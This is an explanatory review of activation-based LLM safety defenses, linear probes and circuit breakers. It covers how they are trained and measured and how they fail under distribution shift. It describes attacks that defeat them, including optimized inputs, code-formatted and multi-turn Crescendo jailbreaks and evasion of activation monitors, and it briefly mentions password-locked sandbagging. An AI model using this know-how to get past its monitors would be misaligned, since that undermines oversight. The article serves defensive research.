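# Do Safety Defenses Based on Internal Activations Survive Distribution Shift?

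## How defenses use a model's internal activations, and how inputs can shift

Activation-based defenses are safety measures for large language models that act on the numbers a model computes while processing text, rather than on the text itself. Developers use them because the main safeguard, training a model to refuse harmful requests, often fails against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Text filters in front of the model catch some of what refusal training misses, but the best filters are also language models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking every request with a comparably capable model could double serving costs. Inspecting the internal numbers takes almost no extra computation because the model computes them anyway. Google DeepMind has already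 deployed activation-based monitors in public versions of Gemini.

The two main designs are probes and circuit breakers. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and raises an alarm when they resemble those of harmful requests. A circuit breaker changes the model itself, through further training, to disrupt harmful processing so that the output breaks off or turns incoherent. Developers build both from example inputs, and users then send inputs unlike those examples, a difference researchers call distribution shift. A defense that works only on inputs resembling its training examples offers little protection in practice.

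### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. A series of layers then recomputes each token's list, using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, which papers also call an internal representation or a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in many of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

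Because each layer mixes in information from earlier words, the activation at the last word of a request can carry information about the whole request. That information is hard to read from single numbers in the activation, since each number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, as Fomin (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Directions have proved more useful. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of all the numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the point as lying at some distance along each of thousands of directions at once, many of which correspond to features of the input.

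The idea owes much to a 2013 finding described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). In the language models of that time, subtracting the numbers for "queen" from the numbers for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". That suggests there is a single direction for gender, which could be added to or subtracted from any word.

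Researchers look for a harmfulness direction in much the same way. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, record the activation at a fixed layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 prompts of each sort, then rescaled the result to length one. A difference between two averages could be an accident of the two prompt sets. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers stronger evidence from an intervention. It reports that pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. It also finds that this direction differs from the one that controls whether the model refuses.

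Researchers only partly understand why training should produce such directions. Lee and colleagues describe theoretical results in which the usual objective of predicting the next token favors linear structure, but those results cover only a model's last layer, and many probes use middle layers. There are also exceptions, such as models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. Results also depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. The dataset is the main difficulty for a safety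 defense, because nobody can fix in advance what users will type.

### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. If an activation had only three numbers (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the score would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 1 would trigger one here. Geometrically, the score measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. Developers find w and b by fitting them to activations from labeled examples, usually with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for separating two classes.

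A request has many tokens, but the developer needs one verdict. One solution is to read the activations at a single token. Fomin, for instance, uses the last token of the user's message, where information from the whole message can accumulate. The alternative is pooling, which combines the readings at many tokens into one score. Averaging counts every token equally, so a short harmful passage can be lost among thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum keeps that passage detectable, but one odd token in a harmless document can trigger a false alarm. Some probes also learn which tokens to weight more heavily, or replace the linear formula with a small neural network.

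A probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. When it raises an alarm, the operator decides what to do, and may block the request or end the reply. The operator may also build a cascade, in which the probe, which needs little compute, handles the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a larger model. A circuit breaker changes the model itself and raises no separate alarm. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, describes this as the difference between representation reading and representation control. The main version of the method, representation rerouting, retrains the model so that its activations during harmful output become orthogonal to the original ones. An operator can change a probe's threshold in an afternoon, but adjusting a circuit breaker requires training the model again. A false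 alarm from a probe blocks or delays a harmless request, while a circuit breaker triggered by mistake can turn the answer to one into gibberish.

Researchers hoped both designs would withstand shift better than text filters. An attacker can reword a request endlessly, but a model must still compute a harmful answer to give one, and Zou and colleagues argued that the internal representation behind that answer is independent of the attack that elicited it. But there is also a worry that an activation depends on everything in the input, including parts unrelated to harm. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that directions for factuality and for ethics could reverse within a few exchanges, so that false answers scored as factual and true ones as not.

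### Four kinds of shift

The most ordinary kind of shift is a change of source or topic. A developer trains a defense on one collection of prompts, then uses it on prompts from other people with other interests. Kramár and colleagues tested this by training on harmless traffic from one Google product and testing on traffic from another. Text filters, too, can miss more attacks or flag more harmless prompts after such a shift. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested filters for prompt injection, an attack that slips unauthorized instructions into a model's input. One filter caught nearly all attacks in most subject areas but only 43.5% of those in prompts about code. Another kept its detection rate on legal text but wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless legal prompts.

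Fomin gives a reason to expect the same from probes. Many public datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can score well by detecting a dataset's formatting, such as the layout of corporate emails in a harmless collection, rather than harm. Researchers can check for this with a leave-one-dataset-out test. They train the classifier on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset.

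A new surface form changes how a request is written but not its meaning. Examples include translations, typing errors, more polite phrasing and unusual formats. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, isolated the effect of phrasing by writing 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same.

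Inputs can also shift in length or conversational context. A probe trained on short prompts may be applied to a request buried in a large body of code, or to a conversation that begins innocently and turns harmful after several exchanges. Kramár and colleagues trained on attacks of under 10,000 tokens and tested on inputs that included harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Longer inputs can cause problems even when the individual words are ordinary, because the pooling rule has far more readings to combine and each activation reflects far more preceding text.

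In the remaining kind of shift, an attacker searches for an input that defeats this particular defense, trying variations and keeping what works. Researchers call such attacks adaptive. Many test sets contain published jailbreaks, which are not adaptive because their inventors aimed them at other targets. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four internal detectors against twelve families of published jailbreaks and state that adaptive attacks lie outside their study. Shire and Kim set the same limit for their text filters. Zou and colleagues note that they tested their probes only against attackers who did not know a probe was there.

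Good average performance on new topics, new wording and longer inputs does not establish that a defense will hold against such an attacker. An average weights each kind of failure by how often it occurs in the test set, but an attacker needs to find only one failure and can then reuse it. If a defense stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A real attacker does better by learning from failed attempts. The results for Gemini fit this reasoning. Kramár and colleagues report that the improvements that helped with long prompts did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

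### Measuring a defense

Researchers usually evaluate circuit breakers by attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output from the defended model. In most studies, another language model judges whether an output is harmful, and this can inflate the rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 outputs that a widely used automatic judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of giving real, actionable help.

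A probe's detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that trigger an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers therefore choose the false-alarm rate first, often 1%. They score a sample of harmless prompts, set the threshold so that that share of the prompts scores above it, and report the detection rate at that threshold.

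When harmful requests are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a probe with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alarms is real.

Statisticians call ignoring this the base-rate fallacy, and computer security researchers faced it long before language model researchers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such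 systems more than missed attacks do. The problem is worse when harmful requests are rarer. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict misbehavior before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. At that rate, almost nine in ten alarms from the probe in the example would be correct.

Many papers instead summarize a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient but also a weakness. As Tehabsim and colleagues explain, it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 30% or 50% that no operator would accept, so performance at a 1% false-alarm rate contributes very little.

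To see how much this can hide, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests catches 90% of harmful ones. Then suppose one of the curves moves while the threshold stays where it is.

| Change in the inputs | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 90% | 0.995 |
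| Harmful scores fall by one standard deviation | 1.0% | 61% | 0.967 |
| Harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 90% | 0.986 |

In the second row, the probe misses 39 of the 100 harmful requests, up from 10. In the third row, it wrongly flags about 34,000 harmless requests per million, up from 9,999. The AUROC would look excellent in either case. The threshold is in the thin tail of the harmless scores and the lower part of the harmful scores, so a modest shift in scores moves many requests across it without changing the overall ranking much.

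Real probes behave this way. Karne set a linear probe's threshold to give 1% false alarms on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and kept it fixed. The probe flagged 94% of the harmful requests when they were worded bluntly, 79% when they were worded directly and 43% when they were worded indirectly. The AUROC values were 1.00, 0.98 and 0.91. Some detectors are much more sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues describe one based on how a prompt's activations compare with stored examples from layer to layer. It caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, with an AUROC of 0.94 for that family.

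Harmless inputs also shift, and a defense's false-alarm rate in use then differs from the rate it was set for. Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. Across four models, the probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts in one collection of user traffic and 15% to 26% in another. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms back to about 5%, but it lowered the average detection rate over the twelve jailbreak families from 95% to 71% on the model where the probe did best, and from 77% to 40% on the model where it did worst.

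## How circuit breakers work and what their first tests showed

Whether a circuit breaker triggers on an unfamiliar request depends on how training changed the model's activations. In 2024, Zou and colleagues used representation rerouting to train circuit breakers into two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Attacks then succeeded far less often, even kinds that were not in the training data. Other groups have since re-tested the released models or trained their own versions and found weaknesses that the first tests missed.

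### Training a model to reroute harmful activations

Rerouting needs a circuit breaker set of harmful text, whose processing the training should disrupt, and a retain set of text that the model should process as before. To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and requests that models tend to refuse too readily.

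When a model that already refuses harmful requests is given one, it mostly computes the activations of a refusal, so training on those activations would disrupt refusals instead of harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept the harmful answers, so that the model processed harmful content with no request to refuse. For Llama-3, they also put examples of refusals in the retain set. Adding examples that get past the refusals cut average attack success over six kinds of attack from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set cut it further, to 0.6%, but harmed the model's general abilities.

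Training compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has small sets of extra weights that training can adjust. Both copies read the same example, and the training program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. For a harmful example, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of original and new activation)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. It is their dot product, computed as for a linear probe, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

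Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the original was (3, 4). If training moves it to (4, 3), the dot product of the two activations is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the loss has barely fallen. If training moves it to (−4, 3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the activations are orthogonal and the loss is zero.

For an example from the retain set, the loss is the straight-line distance between the original and new activations, which is zero only if the two are identical. The table shows both losses for the same original activation, (3, 4).

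| New activation | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (6, 8) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1.00 | 0 | 10.00 |

Doubling the activation's length, as in the third row, doesn't change the rerouting loss, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. The last row shows why the loss includes ReLU. Without it, training would keep pushing the new activation past a right angle to the original until the two pointed in opposite directions, and the new activation would still lie along the same line as the original.

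Only two directions in a plane are at right angles to (3, 4), but in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's activations, almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to a given activation, with a cosine typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The rerouting loss therefore pushes a harmful activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one. This helps explain why a triggered model tends to produce gibberish instead of a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues mention steering toward a refusal as an option for future work. They also tried sending harmful activations toward random targets. On Llama-3, one version of this failed to train, and another worked but left average attack success at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

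The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change during training. At step t out of T,

rerouting weight = α(1 − t/2T)

retain weight = α·t/2T

where α is a constant, set to 10 for Llama-3. The weights start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and finish at 5 each. Early training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful activations, and later training increasingly restores whatever harmless processing got damaged along the way. The whole procedure took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

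### Why the defense might not depend on the attack

Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic". The usual alternative, adversarial training, trains a model to resist example attacks, but nobody can list every attack in advance. Rerouting instead needs a list of harmful outputs, which is shorter and easier to define. Because the model writes its answer token by token, the circuit breaker can also interrupt at any step, so an attacker has to keep control throughout the answer.

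The argument assumes that the activations behind a harmful answer look much the same whichever input led to it. If they don't, a harmful request with an unusual format or phrasing can get through. The argument also assumes that the training examples cover the kinds of harm people will ask about, and a harmful request on an unusual topic can get through if they don't.

### The original results

The main test used harmful requests from HarmBench, delivered in ten ways. A language model judged the answers, and Zou and colleagues checked its judgments by hand. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

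| Kind of input | Attack success, original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks evolved by automated search | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Model-written prompts developed on other targets | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Model-written prompts revised after each reply | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Requests with an optimized string of text added | 44.5% | 2.5% |
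| Translations into six languages | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Replies whose opening the attacker supplies | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimized numbers in place of input text | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Direct changes to internal activations | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The last three kinds require more access than an ordinary chat user has, and they account for about two thirds of the drop in the average. Success fell from 85.5% to 7.2% on those three and from 17.8% to 2.4% on the other seven. Among inputs made of ordinary text, prompts that another language model revised after seeing the target's replies succeeded most often. The same was true on Mistral-7B, where these prompts still succeeded 23.3% of the time, although average success fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

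These attacks were new to the model in that its training data contained no attacks, but Zou and colleagues chose their training settings by checking them against a fixed set of attacks from HarmBench.

The best support for the claim that circuit breakers work independently of the attack comes from a comparison with a version of Mistral-7B adversarially trained against the optimized strings. Those strings succeeded against that model 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than against the circuit-breaker version (11.2%). But the two kinds of model-written prompt succeeded 68.7% and 59.9% of the time against the adversarially trained model, compared with 17.5% and 23.3% against the circuit-breaker version. The rerouted models also kept almost all of their general ability. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00.

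Zou and colleagues then added circuit breakers to a model that accepts images. They tested it on 133 harmful requests about pictures, with an attacker free to alter the pixels. The original model complied with 91.0% of the requests and the protected one with 14.3%. Instructing the original model to avoid harmful answers worked fairly well on unaltered images but did not help under attack, when the model complied with 96.2% of the requests. The circuit breaker result drew attention because researchers had tried for a decade to make image classifiers withstand altered pixels, and had failed to do so without a large loss of accuracy.

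Another test covered agents, meaning models that act by calling software functions, for example to send an email. On 100 requests for harmful actions, circuit breakers reduced Llama-3-8B's compliance from 58% to 8%. When the model had to begin its reply with a function call, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. Zou and colleagues had added harmful image and function-call examples to the training data, which limits what the image and agent tests can show about distribution shift. The results show that developers can extend the method to new settings, but the tests did not address whether a circuit breaker trained only on conversations would protect an agent.

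### Probes trained on the same data

To compare changing activations with reading them, Zou and colleagues trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, on the same two sets of examples. Each probe read every token of the model's reply. If any token scored above the threshold, the reply ended and was replaced with a refusal. They set the thresholds so that the model refused about the same share of harmless requests from real users with the probes as with the circuit breakers.

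| Defense | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Neural network probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1% | 11.2% |

The figures are average attack success over five of the ten kinds of input. Circuit breakers did best on both models, but the neural network probe came close on Mistral-7B and slightly beat them on two of the five kinds. The probes would probably do worse in practice, because the attackers did not know about them and the tests allowed a high false-alarm rate. Llama-3 refused 6.2% of harmless requests with either defense, up from 2.2% with no defense, so the probes alone wrongly blocked about 4% of them. At the 1% false-alarm rate that later studies often use, the probes would have caught fewer attacks.

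Zou and colleagues attribute the probes' performance to continuous monitoring. The probes could detect an attack at any token of the answer, while a filter that reads only the request has one chance. Developers can also combine probes with circuit breakers, using a probe to detect that a circuit breaker has triggered and then replacing the gibberish with a clear message.

### Dependence on topic and wording

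To test whether protection carries over to unfamiliar topics, Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Each model had strong protection within its own training category. Its protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Protection carried over better from broad training categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, than from narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

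The Llama-3 results are therefore much better evidence that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack than that they work regardless of the topic. A developer who leaves one kind of harm out of the training data cannot count on training against other kinds to prevent it. In the same experiment on Mistral-7B, however, protection was fairly stable across categories. Zou and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that Mistral-7B had little prior refusal training, so even plain harmful requests produced harmful activations for the method to work on.

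To find where the disruption occurs, Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. The activations barely differed at layer 5, but the cosine similarity between them changed dramatically from layer 10 onward. This was expected, since layer 10 is the first layer where training applied the loss. The change appeared before the model had written any words of its own. The activation vectors also often became much longer, even though the loss does not depend on their length.

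In a variant tested on Mistral-7B, disguising the spelling of one key word in the supplied opening delayed the circuit breaker. It triggered only after the model had started writing, and the cosine fell only slightly. The answer still broke down before it revealed anything useful, and Zou and colleagues describe such late triggering as common under attack. But if a disguised word can delay the circuit breaker, the activations behind a harmful answer are not fully independent of the input. These were individual examples, so they cannot show how often a disguise would defeat the defense altogether.

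### Attacks aimed at the defense

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), the first published re-test, came within weeks. It again tested the attack that replaces input text with optimized numbers. The original evaluation had reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral, but Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% on both.

This attack feeds raw numbers into the model, which requires running the model directly, so users of a commercial chatbot cannot do it. Schwinn and Geisler call this "an unrealistically strong threat model" for proprietary systems and consider it relevant mainly to models whose weights are public. Their result shows that the original low figures reflected a weak version of the attack, but not that circuit breakers are unusually fragile, because the attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without them.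 Since earlier research had found that attacks of this kind almost always succeed, Schwinn and Geisler suggest using them as a sanity check on evaluations that report high robustness.

The measured success rate of these attacks depends partly on the judge. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of attack on the released Llama-3 model, keeping the best of six attempts at each request. The HarmBench judge counted 90% of the requests as successes, while StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful an answer is, counted 29%. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge's verdict often depends on the first words of an answer, even when the rest is nonsense. That would particularly inflate the figures for circuit breakers, because a triggered model often starts to comply and then produces nonsense.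 Schwinn and Geisler also used the HarmBench judge, but they found only one false positive when they checked a sample of outputs by hand.

Attacks made of ordinary text are a more realistic threat. Simko and colleagues found that a standard automated search for such attacks succeeded on 2.9% of requests, in line with the original paper. A newer, stronger search succeeded on 13.8%, compared with 52.5% on the undefended model. Both searches used their default configurations and were not adjusted for circuit breakers.

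*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses with attacks tuned to each one and backed by large amounts of computing power. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench. This is the strongest evidence against the original claim, because the defense was supposed to work against any text, and these attacks used text rather than feeding the model raw numbers as Schwinn and Geisler did.

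Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on existing attacks and then fail on new ones. That explanation fits circuit breakers less well than the other defenses, because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers, without any attacks, to avoid that problem. A likelier explanation is that training on a few thousand examples changes the activations those examples produce, and a thorough search can find inputs that lead to harmful answers through other activations. Inputs optimized to evade activation monitors have also succeeded.

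Circuit breakers seem to resist interventions that are the same for every input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to recover an ability that a model shows only when given a password. A fixed edit to the model's activations recovered 99% of the ability from an ordinary locked model, but none when representation rerouting protected the lock. This is probably because the rerouting acts again each time the model computes a token, undoing the edit further along. The paper adds that stronger attacks, optimized separately for each input, do break circuit breakers.

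### The cost to harmless requests

Zou and colleagues checked for unnecessary refusals on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, well below the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time. Soon after the models' release, outside researchers tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate on these prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%, while Claude 3 Opus refused 9%.

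The two results are compatible. Most real conversations come nowhere near a harmful topic, so a defense that overreacts to such topics looks fine on average. The outside researchers repeated the WildChat test on a smaller sample and also saw only a modest rise. They suspected that the model had begun reacting to words such as "illegal" with less regard for the request as a whole. Word matching cannot be the full explanation, because the model also recognized harmful requests that contained no such words. Still, part of the improvement in safety came from treating more requests as unacceptable, which any defense can do.

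Counting refusals can miss the problem, since garbled text does not count as a refusal. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained new circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them with attacks developed on other models. The attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-3 and 1% on Mistral. But on 1,320 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the Llama-3 version produced garbled text 77.1% of the time and the Mistral version 22.1%.

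Other measurements showed little sign of this. The Llama-3 model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Its refusal rate on the same 1,320 prompts dropped from 66.0% to 17.4%, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who counted only refusals. The undefended Llama-3 had already resisted about 99% of the transferred attacks, so in this test the circuit breakers could add almost no protection but could still make the model much worse.

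These figures do not apply directly to the models that Zou and colleagues released. Wertheizer and colleagues used different training data and applied the loss to layers 18 to 30 instead of layers 10 and 20. They were also comparing circuit breakers with a defense of their own. The 77.1% may reflect that configuration more than the method in general. Still, it suggests that the balance between the two losses is delicate, and that an evaluation should include harmless prompts close to the boundary and check whether the answers make sense.

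### Unfamiliar formats

A success rate shows whether an attack worked, but it does not show whether the circuit breaker changed the activations as intended. Simko and colleagues measured this directly. They took 159 harmful requests and answers and produced altered versions with random capital letters or in five other languages. For each version they computed

carry-over = change in activation for the altered text ÷ change in activation for the original text

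where the change is the difference that circuit-breaker training made. A value of 1 means that the defense moves the activations of the altered text as far as those of the original, and a value near 0 means that it hardly responds. Taking the lowest value for each request and then averaging, they obtained 0.63 when they measured change by distance and 0.49 when they measured it by direction.

By this measure, the rerouting is only about half to two thirds as strong on the least favorable version of a text. That contradicts the strict claim that the harmful process looks the same in every format. A partial change may still be enough to ruin an answer, so the weaker rerouting need not mean that half of such attacks succeed. In the original tests, translated requests succeeded only 3.5% of the time.

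Simko and colleagues attribute the weakness to the loss, which compares each harmful activation only with its own earlier version. The loss doesn't draw the new harmful activations together or keep them apart from harmless ones, so the activations for an altered request can end up almost anywhere. Their own defense adds both requirements and also trains on examples produced by attacking the model's activations. It raised the carry-over to 0.80 by distance and 0.70 by direction, and it reduced the success rate of the attack with optimized numbers from 29% to 5% by the stricter judge.

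In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested rerouting on a slightly newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, against six unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks succeeded 7.8% of the time on average. Three kinds never succeeded, two succeeded 1.0% and 6.3% of the time, and requests written as computer code succeeded 40% of the time. Results on a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, were similar, with 32% for code. Code requests succeeded 68.5% of the time on Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and 72% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so circuit breakers did help against this format, but much less than against the others.

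One of the perfect scores was on requests written in cipher, none of which obtained a harmful answer. However, in a separate count of outputs from a circuit-breaker model, all 200 answers to such requests were broken or repetitive text. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt harmful answers, but without a matching set of harmless requests in cipher, we can't tell whether the model was responding to the harmful content or to the unusual format.

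Yang and colleagues try to explain why defenses of this type remain imperfect with a theorem that, outside the linear case, no edit to activations can remove all information about harmfulness and still preserve useful information. The theorem is too strong as stated. If only the first number in an activation carries information about harm and the second varies independently, replacing the first with its average removes that information and leaves the second untouched. A weaker version is more plausible. In Yang and colleagues' plots of real activations, a curved boundary separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts, but where the two overlap, a defense has to either miss some harmful requests or disrupt some harmless ones.

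These format tests and the original evaluation all used single requests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reported that attacks that build up over several turns succeeded 54.2% of the time against the released Llama-3 model.

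## Why circuit breakers fail in conversations of several turns

Circuit breakers are supposed to trigger on a harmful answer regardless of the input that led to it. Conversations are a hard test of this because earlier turns change the activations of every later word. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that experienced human testers using several turns could get a model with representation rerouting to give harmful answers to 51.7% of requests. Six automated single-turn attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%. A team at Microsoft later examined the model's activations to find out why, and other researchers have tried to fix the problem by changing the training.

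### How context changes the activations of the same words

The sentence "Add the second liquid slowly while stirring" is harmless in a conversation about mayonnaise but harmful in one about explosives. A defense therefore needs information about the topic of the conversation. The activations for the sentence can reflect that topic because they carry information from earlier tokens.

The same dependence on context can make a harmful answer's activations resemble those of harmless answers. This can happen when each request is only a small step from the last, so that the harmful answer follows a long stretch of harmless text. The harmful examples that Zou and colleagues used contained at most one request and one answer, so training did not require the circuit breaker to trigger on the same answers at the end of a long conversation.

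### The Microsoft experiment

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft studied Crescendo, an attack that opens with harmless questions and moves gradually toward a harmful goal. They tested it on the Llama-3-8B model that Zou and colleagues had released with circuit breakers, and on the original model for comparison. For each of ten harmful objectives, they ran 20 automated trials on each model. One language model played the attacker for up to ten turns, and another judged whether the attack had succeeded.

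Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 54.2% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with an average of 3.8% for the single-turn attacks in the original paper. The two figures come from different requests, attackers and judges, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the number of turns. Comparing each figure with its own undefended baseline is fairer. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of single-turn attacks by 90%, from 38.1% to 3.8%, but cut Crescendo's by 16%, from 64.2% to 54.2%.

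Even that small benefit is uncertain. The published percentages match 111 successes in 173 trials on the original model and 83 in 153 on the circuit-breaker model, so the researchers apparently excluded some of the 200 trials per model. With samples of this size, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. The attack's success rate against the circuit-breaker model also ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% depending on the objective. Two of the ten objectives account for about two thirds of the improvement, and on one objective the attack succeeded slightly more often against the defended model than against the original.

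The automated judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match what the researchers considered a successful attack. So for the detailed analysis, they carried out five attacks on the circuit-breaker model by hand, each with a different objective, and confirmed that all five had worked.

### Counting harmful tokens as turns are added

The analysis keeps the model's final, harmful response fixed and varies how much of the conversation comes before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues first gave the model only the last request and the response. They then added the exchange before that, and continued until the model was reading the whole conversation. The words of the response are the same each time, so any change in their activations must come from the context. For each version they computed

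harmful share = response tokens that a classifier labels harmful ÷ all response tokens

If a response has 200 tokens and the classifier labels 150 of them harmful, the share is 75%.

The classifiers were small neural networks, one for each model. To train them, the researchers ran 2,400 examples each from the circuit breaker set and the retain set through each model and recorded the activation at every answer token. Each classifier learned to tell which set a token came from. On held-out single-turn data, accuracy was 0.997 for the original model and 0.999 for the circuit-breaker model.

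On the five conversations, both classifiers tended to label fewer tokens harmful as the researchers added turns, and the largest drop usually came with the first added exchange. One conversation did not show this sharp drop, possibly because its topic was unlike the harmful examples in the training data. With the full conversation included, the activations of the harmful responses were closer to those of harmless text.

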